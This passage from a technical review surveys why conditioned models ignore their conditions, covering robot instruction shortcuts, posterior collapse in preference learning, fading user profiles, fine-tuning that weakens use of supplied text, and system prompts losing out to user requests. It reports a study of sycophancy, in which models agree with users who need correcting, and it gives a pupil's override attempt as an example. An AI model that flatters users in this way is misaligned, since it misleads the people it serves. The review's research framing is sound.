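Zhang and colleagues found a different shortcut by recording where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials.

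To test whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm there, the researchers kept the scene and requested a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the place required by the scene's usual task, the same scene shortcut seen in LIBERO-CF. π0, a variant of it, and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in that object's training demonstrations, although it was now somewhere else. In this instruction shortcut, the instruction changes the output, so the conditional mutual information is well above zero, but the models use the instruction as a label for a remembered place.

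Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of trials, did another task from its training in 15%, and did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in 27%. It still used vision to guide the details of its movements. When the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the wrong object in all nine trials.

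A model can attend to the right object and still fail to reach it. When the named object was moved, attention from its name to the image followed it to its new position in π0.5 but not in π0. Zhang and colleagues then blocked each of two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements. On one route, image tokens pick up the object's name and pass on its location. On the other, the action tokens read the instruction directly. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, the model still succeeded in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict between the two routes.

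Strengthening the whole instruction may not help, because it strengthens both routes. Zhang and colleagues tried a run-time method from Fang and colleagues that amplifies the instruction's effect. The average rate of reaching moved objects fell from 62.6% to 61.1%. For a can of soup, it fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm usually gripped the butter now in the soup's old place.

The cause is again redundancy in the data, this time between the instruction and the movement. If "pick up the soup" always leads to the same spot in training, the robot can learn to reach for that spot without looking for the soup. Putting several tasks in each scene doesn't fix this. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes with up to 16 tasks, and its performance did depend on the instruction. On tasks about spatial relations, its intent score was 99.1% with instructions and 16.0% with empty ones. But when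 objects swapped places, the score still fell to 45.5%.

Chen and colleagues therefore add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene has changed, and train on each matching pair together. In simulation, success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success at unseen positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. But the robot has to be able to see which movement the scene requires. When the researchers mirrored some scenes front to back, the required movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks then fell from 94% to 24%.

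## User profiles and preference variables that carry no information

People seldom write down all their tastes, so a developer can train one network to infer a user's tastes from past choices and pass them to a second network as a latent variable, which serves as the condition. The second network may ignore this condition, as robots ignore instructions given in words. The first network can also end up producing the same values for every user, so that the condition carries no information about their tastes.

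### Variational autoencoders and posterior collapse

Many methods for learning such a variable build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data. A VAE processes a sentence x in three steps.

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of the latent variable z. These numbers define a normal distribution, the approximate posterior q(z|x).
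2. The program draws a random z from this distribution.
3. The decoder receives z and gives the original sentence a probability, p(x|z).

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, averaged over random draws of z. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution that is the same for every sentence. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so that a random z from the prior decodes to something plausible.

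The penalty also charges for information. For one dimension it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every sentence costs nothing and carries no information. If the mean for some sentence is 1 instead, the cost for that sentence is half a nat. Averaged over the data, the penalty is never smaller than the information that z carries about x.

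In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every input and the decoder ignores the latent variable z. A strong decoder makes this more likely. The ELBO can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability the whole model assigns to the data. If the decoder can already predict the data as well as possible without z, using z cannot raise the ELBO, because any improvement in reconstruction increases the penalty by at least as much.

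### The dispute over the cause

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, ran into this problem with a VAE for text. Their decoder predicted each word from z and the preceding words, so it could work as an ordinary language model. In nearly all their training runs the penalty fell to zero. They suggest that the random draws make z noisy early in training, so the decoder first learns to rely on the preceding words. After that, almost no gradient reaches the encoder.

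Two remedies are meant to make the VAE use its latent variable, z. KL annealing multiplies the KL penalty by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, and word dropout hides some of the preceding words from the decoder. With these remedies the VAE used z a little, but its test loss was 101, against 100 for an ordinary language model. The VAE did better only when neither model could see any preceding words, which are an easier source of information than z. Its loss was then 125, against 135 for the language model.

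Many later papers blamed the KL penalty and tried to weaken it. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) challenged this in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* by analysing a VAE with a linear decoder, which is far from powerful. Dimensions of z could still collapse, even when training maximised log p(x) directly, with no KL penalty. They proved that in this linear model the ELBO adds no bad local optima where training could get stuck.

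The deciding factor was the observation noise, the variation that the decoder treats as random error. If a developer fixes the noise variance above the variance of the data in some direction, the model gains nothing by learning that direction. In larger VAEs with 200 latent dimensions, trained on handwritten digits, 90% of the dimensions collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 27% at 1 and none at 0.01. But the model with no collapsed dimensions fitted the data much worse than the one with 27%. The model that fitted best learned its own noise level, and 48% of its dimensions collapsed.

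The two sides are closer than the title suggests. Lucas and colleagues point out that raising the noise in such a model can have the same effect on the networks' training as raising the weight on the penalty. They also found that after annealing, collapse typically returned once the penalty reached full strength.

Later theory has not settled why the posterior collapses. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that it collapses exactly when the fitted decoder gives the data the same probability for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule but doesn't explain why training arrives at such a decoder. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for collapse, which begins when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. *λ-VAE* (2026)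 offers another formal account.

### Variational Preference Learning

If an ordinary reward model gives two responses the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If half of all users prefer detailed answers and half prefer concise ones, a single set of scores can do no better than rate the two kinds equally. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, therefore give the reward model a latent variable for each user. An encoder reads several of the user's choices and outputs a distribution over z. The decoder is a reward model that scores each response given z, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. Training maximises

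E[log P(the user's choices | z)] − β × KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Apart from the usual choices, the method (VPL for short) only needs to know which ones came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues reported improvements of 10% to 25% over existing methods on language data.

However, the conditions for collapse are all present. The decoder receives the whole prompt and both responses, and people often agree about which response is better. Suppose two equally common types of user agree on 90% of pairs. Giving the model the user's type reduces its prediction loss by at most 1 bit on each disputed pair, or 0.1 bits per choice on average.

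### Reversing a user's choices

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL collapses. They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite tastes. An encoder that represents tastes should give this user a different z from the original user's.

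The first test used a simple dataset about pets, in which two types of user disagree only about dogs and cats. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the encoder's means and left the variances almost unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter model, neither changed, so the encoder's output did not depend on what the user preferred.

Their other measure counts active units, the latent dimensions whose mean varies between users:

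active units = number of dimensions u for which Var(μ_u) > δ

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced this statistic with a threshold δ of 0.01, because dimensions fell into two widely separated groups in every case examined. Kim and Kim used 0.005. If a dimension's mean is 0.9 for half the users and −0.9 for the rest, the mean's variance is 0.81 and the dimension counts as active. If the mean stays between −0.05 and 0.05, its variance is at most 0.0025 and the dimension counts as inactive.

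Both measures assess only the encoder. To check the decoder, Kim and Kim applied a replacement test to the latent variable z. They replaced z with random noise from the prior and compared the probabilities of the user's actual choices. In collapsed models the difference was negligible.

In the main experiments, each simulated user always chose the response that GPT-4 had scored higher on one quality. One dataset had two types of user (helpfulness and honesty), and the other added two more (instruction-following and truthfulness). The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's results for VPL and for Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL).

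| User types | Penalty weight β | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3×10⁻⁷ | 62.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 73% |
| Two | 3×10⁻⁶ | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Two | 3×10⁻⁵ | 62.3% | 14% | 62.7% | 70% |
| Four | 3×10⁻⁷ | 56.9% | 0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| Four | 3×10⁻⁶ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Four | 3×10⁻⁵ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 77% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty and did no better than an ordinary reward model with one set of scores for everybody, which reached 57.1%.

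### What accuracy and active units miss

With two types, the collapse does not show up in accuracy. VPL scored 62.0% with no active units and 62.4% with 88% of units active, while the ordinary reward model scored 62.3%.

The same figures show that an active latent variable can be almost useless. With 88% of its units active, VPL beat the ordinary reward model by 0.12 points, less than the variation between training runs. A unit counts as active if its value varies between users' codes, whatever the cause. For example, the codes could vary with the subjects of the prompts each user happened to judge, which would give the decoder no information about the user's taste.

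The collapse is also hard to explain by the KL penalty alone. With two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest penalty weight, 3×10⁻⁷, but not at one ten times larger. If the means of all 1,024 latent dimensions moved from 0 to 1, the divergence would be 512 nats, which at the smallest weight adds only about 0.00015 to the loss. A variable that raised accuracy by several points would easily lower the loss by more than that. Training seems to have missed a better solution, much as Bowman and colleagues described.

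Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Noisy choices and complex text make z unstable during training, so the decoder learns to ignore it, and the decoder can already predict most choices from the prompt and responses. Once the decoder ignores z, even a weak penalty can pull the encoder's outputs to the prior, because nothing opposes it. Their plots fit this explanation, because the encoder's outputs carried some signal early in training and then drifted to mean 0 and variance 1. Their training settings started the penalty at zero and raised it gradually, but this did not prevent the drift.

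### Swap-guided preference learning

SPL turns the reversal test into part of the training. It has three components.

**A guidance loss.** For each user, the encoder also processes the reversed choices. The loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variances and η balances the two parts. The loss is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. A cosine depends on direction and not on length, so two tiny means with opposite signs can nearly satisfy this loss while telling the decoder very little.

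**A preferential inverse autoregressive flow.** A flow is a series of reversible steps that turns a simple normal distribution into a more complicated one, for example one with several peaks. In SPL the encoder supplies the flow with an extra vector c, which it splits into a part that changes sign when the choices are reversed and a part that stays the same:

c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap)

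If c is (3, 1) for the user and (−1, 1) for the reversed user, then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). At each step, the flow rescales z using only c_s and shifts it using only c_d, so information about the direction of a preference stays separate from background information.

In adaptive latent conditioning, the decoder uses the latent variable z to scale and shift its internal representation of the prompt and response. It can therefore give z more influence when the user's preferences are clear and less when they are uncertain.

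In the four-type experiment with the larger model, VPL with only the guidance loss had no active units and 57.2% accuracy. With only the flow, accuracy was 59.1%. Adding either of the other two components to the flow raised it to 62.1%, and using all three gave 62.2%. The extra computing time was under 2%.

Other experiments also show that the share of active units is a poor measure of usefulness. Removing the guidance loss from SPL in the smaller model lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, but active units fell only from 82% to 79%. When a quarter of the choices in the data were mislabeled, removing adaptive conditioning lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and active units by about 2 points.

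SPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when users supplied only two to four choices instead of up to eight. The simulated users differ only in type, so the results don't show that z captures anything about an individual. A stricter test would replace a user's z with that of a similar user, as Romanova and colleagues did with news histories.

### Collapse when each user's data stay separate

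Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a second report of collapse in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. They studied federated learning, in which each participant trains on private data and shares only model updates. Half the participants had data about helpfulness and half had data about harmlessness, but the two groups were mixed together in plots of VPL's latent variable. The researchers attribute this partly to each participant having little data, which lets the KL penalty outweigh the prediction term.

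The supposedly collapsed model still did better than methods with a single reward. With ten participants and a small Qwen model, its responses beat a fixed baseline on helpfulness 62% of the time, compared with 48% and 49% for two single-reward methods. In another experiment, its helpfulness score was 56% for participants in the training data and 49% for new ones. If z were identical for everybody, it could hardly explain that gap, so the collapse may have been partial, with z helping the model recognise familiar participants. A plot in which groups overlap is weaker evidence of collapse than a test that replaces z and measures the effect on the output.

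One remedy resembles word dropout. The reward model adds a z-based adjustment to a fixed language model's scores, which may already predict the choice well. For the Qwen model, Koo and colleagues switched off those scores with a probability of one half during training, so that the prediction then depended on z alone.

### Written profiles and popular tastes

Writing the user's preferences into the prompt, in words or as numerical weights, avoids the latent variable and its KL penalty, but the model may still give everyone the popular answer. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) calls this group preference collapse and studies it in models that answer questions about images. For instance, if yoga is the most common preference among users, a model may recommend it to someone whose profile names another activity.

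The measure uses yes-or-no questions about items the user does not like. An answer counts as a collapse if the model wrongly says the user prefers the item and the item is more popular than a reference item the user does like. For the models in the table, the prompt included the user's profile and preferences both before and after fine-tuning on data from many users.

| Model | Accuracy on preferences, before → after | Collapse, before → after |
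|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34% → 44% | 62% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 45% → 51% | 59% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40% → 30% | 65% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46% → 59% | 50% → 40% |

Fine-tuning helped most of these models but made the smaller Qwen model less accurate. That model's collapse rate after fine-tuning was 79% when the prompt included ten earlier turns of conversation.

The collapse rate does not distinguish a bias towards popular tastes from a general tendency to say yes. A model that said yes to every question would also score badly, whatever it had learned about popularity. A tester could check for this tendency by counting how often the model wrongly accepts unpopular items.

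Lyu and colleagues propose two causes. Common patterns may swamp rare preferences during training, and the model may fail to pick out the preference that matters for the image and question when it answers. Their method, PrefMoE, represents each preference as a shared average plus a personal offset, gives rare preferences more weight in training, and uses small add-on networks to apply the relevant ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised accuracy to 67% and cut collapse to 12%. Storing information about users was not enough by itself, since giving each user a learned code without the other parts left collapse at 60%.

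PrefMoE receives only a user's identifier and looks up what it learned about that user in training. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model can be trained to read a new user's written profile.

### Profiles in long conversations

A written profile can also lose influence as a conversation grows. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this in a study of sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages for particular fictional users and gave them to 14 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some prompts began with a one-paragraph profile of the user, and in some of these, about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message.

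Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini at the high end. Another user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content. The table shows changes in percentage points from a prompt with neither profile nor conversation.

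| Conversation before the message | Without profile | With profile | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 | +6.97 |
| Unrelated maths, science and coding | −1.45 | +2.42 | +3.87 |
| Conversation with the same user | +1.7 | +3.53 | +1.82 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the intervening text may weaken the profile's influence by putting it further from the message, or that the conversation may reveal the same things about the user and make the profile partly redundant. Redundancy cannot explain the drop to 3.87 points, because the maths and science questions contained nothing about the user, but it could explain the further drop to 1.82.

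The study tested only one conversation length, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect fades. It also measured a harmful effect, a form of over-conditioning, and a profile's useful effects may fade at a different rate. To test whether the effect fades because the profile is too far back or because it is redundant, a developer can keep the conversation the same and move the profile to just before the final message. The effect should return if distance is the cause and stay small if the profile is redundant.

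## Fine-tuning that weakens the use of supplied text

A document in the prompt can be redundant too, because a language model may have learned its contents in pretraining. A conflict test shows whether the model relies on the document or on its parametric knowledge. In one such test, a passage describes an earthquake in 2030 that destroys most of Kabul, and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The model must then answer the question "What is the capital city of Afghanistan?" It will answer Herat if it relies on the passage and Kabul if it relies on parametric knowledge.

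Instruction fine-tuning can make models rely less on supplied text. It should do the opposite, because many of the requests in the training data come with a text to summarise or a table to rank, and the model can't respond well without reading it.

### Context-parametric inversion

The Kabul passage comes from Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public instruction datasets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) for up to two passes through the data, and tested the models every 50 steps. Their main measure, counterfactual accuracy, is the share of outputs that contain the answer the prompt calls for when it conflicts with what the model remembers. They used three sets of conflicts:

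- 400 questions about invented world events, such as the move to Herat
- biographies of 500 real people with some of the facts swapped
- requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy"

Goyal and colleagues found that a model's reliance on the prompt rose and then fell during fine-tuning, a pattern they call context-parametric inversion. It appeared with all three models and all three datasets they tested. As Llama 2 trained on TULU, its overall reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its counterfactual accuracy, which measures how often it follows supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training, rose from 40% to almost 90% on world events, then gradually fell. On sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Telling the model to answer "based on the input context only" did not prevent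 the fall.

Ordinary testing would miss this. Comparing Llama 2 only before and after fine-tuning would show a small improvement, from 30% to 35%. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks also kept rising long after its reliance on the prompt had peaked. One of the four was SQuAD, the reading test from the question-only experiments, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model can often answer correctly from either the passage or what it learned in training.

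### Examples that don't need their context

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the training data. To test whether the model had memorised facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or their capitals, but reliance on passages about capitals still fell. They also tested whether too few examples supplied context by training only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that do, and reliance still fell. It also fell when they trained on SQuAD, where every answer appears word for word in the passage.

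They then removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. This time, reliance on the context barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD. The smaller dataset size can't explain the difference, since the context-only part of Alpaca was also much smaller than the whole.

The removed examples are those whose context repeats what the model already knows, such as an overview of Lionel Messi's career supplied with a question about which country he plays for. Context can also become redundant partway through an answer, because during fine-tuning the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. For example, if the model is asked to list the top scorers from a country named in the context, it can infer the country from the first player's name and predict the rest of the list from memory.

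Redundancy explains why such examples don't teach a model to read its context, but not why they would undo what it has learned. To explain that, Goyal and colleagues look at which examples have the most influence at each stage of training. Under log loss, an example's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose p starts at 0.05 for examples that need their context and 0.6 for redundant ones. Then 1 − p is 0.95 and 0.4, so the examples that need context have more effect, and training shifts attention towards the context. Once the model has learned to read the context, p might be 0.98 for those examples and 0.8 for the redundant ones. Then 1 − p is 0.02 and 0.2, so the redundant examples have more effect. In these, Messi's name predicts the answer better than the context does, so training shifts attention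 back to the name.

They prove that this reversal happens in a one-layer transformer with one attention head, over two training steps at a suitable learning rate. The proof assumes that memory predicts the answers to redundant examples better than the context does. With one head, the name can gain attention only if other tokens lose it, whereas a large model could use different heads for memory and context. The filtering experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

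Filtering works only if the dataset stores the context separately from the request, and many datasets don't. Goyal and colleagues tried two other remedies. Updating only the weights that determine where the model attends helped on world events but not on biographies or sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. Adding counterfactual examples to the Alpaca dataset helped on biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on sayings. It also reduced SQuAD accuracy from 76% to 62%.

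### Scepticism about false text

Lower counterfactual accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, because the passages are false. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. It presented each falsehood both as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and as a short passage with supporting details, such as a career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false text.

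| Model | One sentence, before → after tuning | Passage, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models to reject unsupported falsehoods rather than to ignore context in general. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that pretrained models mostly followed contradictory text at least as often as their tuned versions, but Qwen3-8B followed it more often after tuning.

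Scepticism of this kind doesn't fully explain the inversion. Goyal and colleagues' passages about world events were also coherent, yet reliance on them still fell after peaking. Pandere and colleagues compared only finished models, so they could not have seen a peak during training. A test using text that gives no reason for doubt would show more clearly whether tuning weakens the model's ability to use what it reads.

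### Chat templates and lost context awareness

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) took a long text, inserted an unrelated sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to recall it. They measured recall as the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the reply. Most of the models made more errors after instruction tuning than before.

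The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with its template and 95.8% without it, so tuning had not destroyed its ability to find the sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to give less weight to text marked as the user's. That would fit the switch between using supplied text and using memory that Minder and colleagues found inside Llama.

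Attention weights are consistent with this. In every model they examined, adding the template lowered attention to the user's text and raised attention to the assistant's. When they shifted attention back towards the user's text, the 13B model's recall rose to 93.8%, which closed less than half of the gap to its score without the template. They adjusted only one attention head in each layer, so the test may understate the role of attention. The same change slightly lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic.

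Like Goyal and colleagues, they trace the problem to training examples that don't need the user's text. They scored each response by the share of its tokens' attention that went to the user's messages, using the head in one middle layer where that share was highest. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. These figures are rough, because thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 gave results from 34% down to 4%, and the score counts attention to the question itself as well as to any supplied document.

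Their remedy is an indicator token.

1. Score every response in the fine-tuning data.
2. Add a special token to the user's message wherever the score exceeds 0.6.
3. Fine-tune on the whole dataset as usual, so that the model can learn to associate the token with close use of the user's text.
4. When the model is in use, add the token to any request whose answer should come from the supplied text.

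The table compares Llama 2 7B after ordinary fine-tuning with a second copy trained and tested with the token. MT-Bench is a general test of chat replies, which GPT-4 rates out of 10.

| Training data | Recall of hidden sentence | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.78 → 6.23 |

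The token raised SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but by less than 3 points each time. The large gains in recall came where recall was lowest after ordinary fine-tuning. MT-Bench ratings fell in three of the nine combinations. Those tests also included the token, which a user would have little reason to add to a general request, so some of that drop may be avoidable. Wang and colleagues also warn that the token may pick up other features of the selected examples, such as their style.

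### Training that makes models depend on documents

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's use of supplied text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents. In one version, a language model had written all eight to support the correct answer. In the other, all eight came from a different subject, so a health question might come with sentences about law. Both versions used the same questions and answers.

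They then tested the models on new questions with no documents, with supporting documents, and with documents that pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Documents in fine-tuning | Tested with none | Tested with supporting | Tested with misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Not fine-tuned | 23.4% | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6B | Unrelated | 28.6% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
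| 0.6B | Relevant | 23.2% | 73.8% | 8.9% |
| 14B | Not fine-tuned | 63.5% | 85.4% | 36.9% |
| 14B | Unrelated | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| 14B | Relevant | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

In this experiment, a model that follows a misleading document gets the question wrong, whereas in Goyal and colleagues' tests following the false passage counts as correct. The gap between a model's accuracy with supporting documents and with misleading ones shows how much it relies on the documents. For the 14B model, fine-tuning with unrelated documents lowered the gap from 48.5 points to 43.3, while fine-tuning with relevant ones raised it to 61.3. The other four sizes show the same pattern. Fine-tuning on the questions alone had almost the same effect as adding unrelated documents.

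Training with relevant documents hurts accuracy when the documents are absent. The 14B model's accuracy fell 5.1 points from its level before fine-tuning. The smallest model's accuracy barely fell, but training it with unrelated documents instead raised its accuracy by 5 points.

### Context and weights as alternative carriers

Suppose a customer-service model has to apply one of eight equally likely refund policies. It takes 3 bits to specify which one. The model's weights must store those 3 bits if the prompts never state the policy, but don't need to store any of them if every prompt does. Either the context or the weights can therefore supply the same information.

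Uzunoglu and colleagues make this precise. Let τ stand for the task, here the policy in force, and W for the model's weights, so that I(W;τ) is the information the weights hold about the task. Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of this information that allows some model with k tokens of context to keep its average error at or below ρ. Then, for any longer context of m tokens that includes the original k,

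I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with a longer context can always ignore the extra tokens and do what a model with a shorter context does, so it never needs more information in its weights. This proves that the weights *can* hold less when the context is longer, but not that training will produce such weights.

Other experiments suggest that training often does. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention weights of the 4B model, it scored 12 points lower with misleading documents and 2.2 points higher with supporting documents than when they fine-tuned only the MLP weights, which researchers often link to stored facts. When a model was pretrained on long books, its accuracy on short questions peaked when it saw about 2,000 tokens at a time and fell with longer stretches. This is weaker evidence, because changing the length of the text also changes things other than the amount of useful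 information in it.

Helpful context did not always have this effect. The researchers also trained small models on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. More examples made the models more dependent on them for operations on bits and strings, but not for digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on context when using it is easier than learning the rule. They found that training gradients shrank with more examples only in the bit and string tasks, but gradient size is an indirect measure of ease.

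### Tuning with and without context

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, made a similar comparison with general instruction data. They trained two copies of each of three models on about 29,000 examples, one copy with relevant passages and the other without. They tested both copies on 11 datasets that supplied the relevant text.

| Model | Average, trained without → with passages | Conflicting passages only |
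|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% → 59.2% | 54.1% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% → 61.5% | 60.7% → 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% → 66.5% | 58.2% → 71.0% |

When the tests supplied no text, the models trained with passages did worse than the others. Lee and colleagues also trained models on false facts. Models trained without passages memorised more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones than models trained with passages that stated the falsehoods. This is what one would expect if a model can draw a fact from either its context or its weights, because less of the false information has to be stored in the weights when the passages supply it.

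A developer may need a model that can use both sources. Among single models, an even mix of examples with and without passages gave the best balance. Keeping two models and sending each prompt to the appropriate one did slightly better, averaging 56.7% against 55.6% for a mixed model, but the developer then has to maintain both.

### What decides the direction

Lee and colleagues note that the datasets in the earlier studies, where fine-tuning made models rely less on supplied text, contained no external knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues also saw reliance fall when every training example came with a passage that contained the answer.

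The results are easier to reconcile if the effect of fine-tuning depends on how much the context adds to the information already stored in the weights. Reliance on context stopped falling on SQuAD once Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that the model could answer most easily from memory. Qwen3 models became more dependent on context after training with supporting documents, which raised the 14B model's accuracy from 63.5% to 85.4% even before fine-tuning. Training with unrelated documents, which didn't help answer the questions, reduced reliance.

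Lee and colleagues and Uzunoglu and colleagues report results only for finished models, which can't show whether reliance on supplied text was higher earlier in training. Goyal and colleagues' theory also predicts that a model will gradually memorise the answers to examples that once needed their context, making the context redundant. Qwen3 models still depended heavily on documents after five passes through the data, so any such effect was too weak to reverse the trend there. The training experiments also used supervised fine-tuning on models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which also go through extensive reinforcement learning.

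Before fine-tuning, developers can estimate how much the context adds to each training example by comparing the probability that the untuned model gives to the correct answer with and without it. This comparison yields the example's contribution to CXMI. If the context raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, it adds 0.08 bits, and the example does little to train the model to use the context. If it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, it adds 5.5 bits. Goyal and colleagues' filter uses only the probability without context, so it would keep a hard question that came with a useless document. The Qwen3 results suggest that such examples also weaken reliance on context, and comparing the two probabilities would identify them.

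## System prompts that lose their effect

Like a supplied document, a system prompt can conflict with what the model learned in training. It can also conflict with a user's request for something the operator has ruled out. Developers settle conflicts between instructions with the instruction hierarchy, a rule that an instruction from a higher-ranking source overrides a conflicting one from a lower-ranking source. In the version that Kariyappa and Suh use, the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation and the output of tools such as web search. If the system prompt tells a tutor to give only hints and a pupil writes "just tell me the answer", the tutor should still give a hint. If the pupil asks for the hint in Spanish, the tutor should comply, because the request doesn't conflict with the system prompt.

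Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn in training to rank the system prompt above user requests. The ranking can fail like any other learned behaviour, since no program enforces it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual kind of training set. It mixes requests that fit the system prompt, which the model should follow, with requests that conflict with it, which the model should ignore.

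A system prompt can lose its effect in three ways. The model may follow the user's instructions when they conflict with the prompt, the prompt's influence may fade as a conversation grows, or the model may miss some of the prompt's rules when many apply at once.

### Losing a conflict

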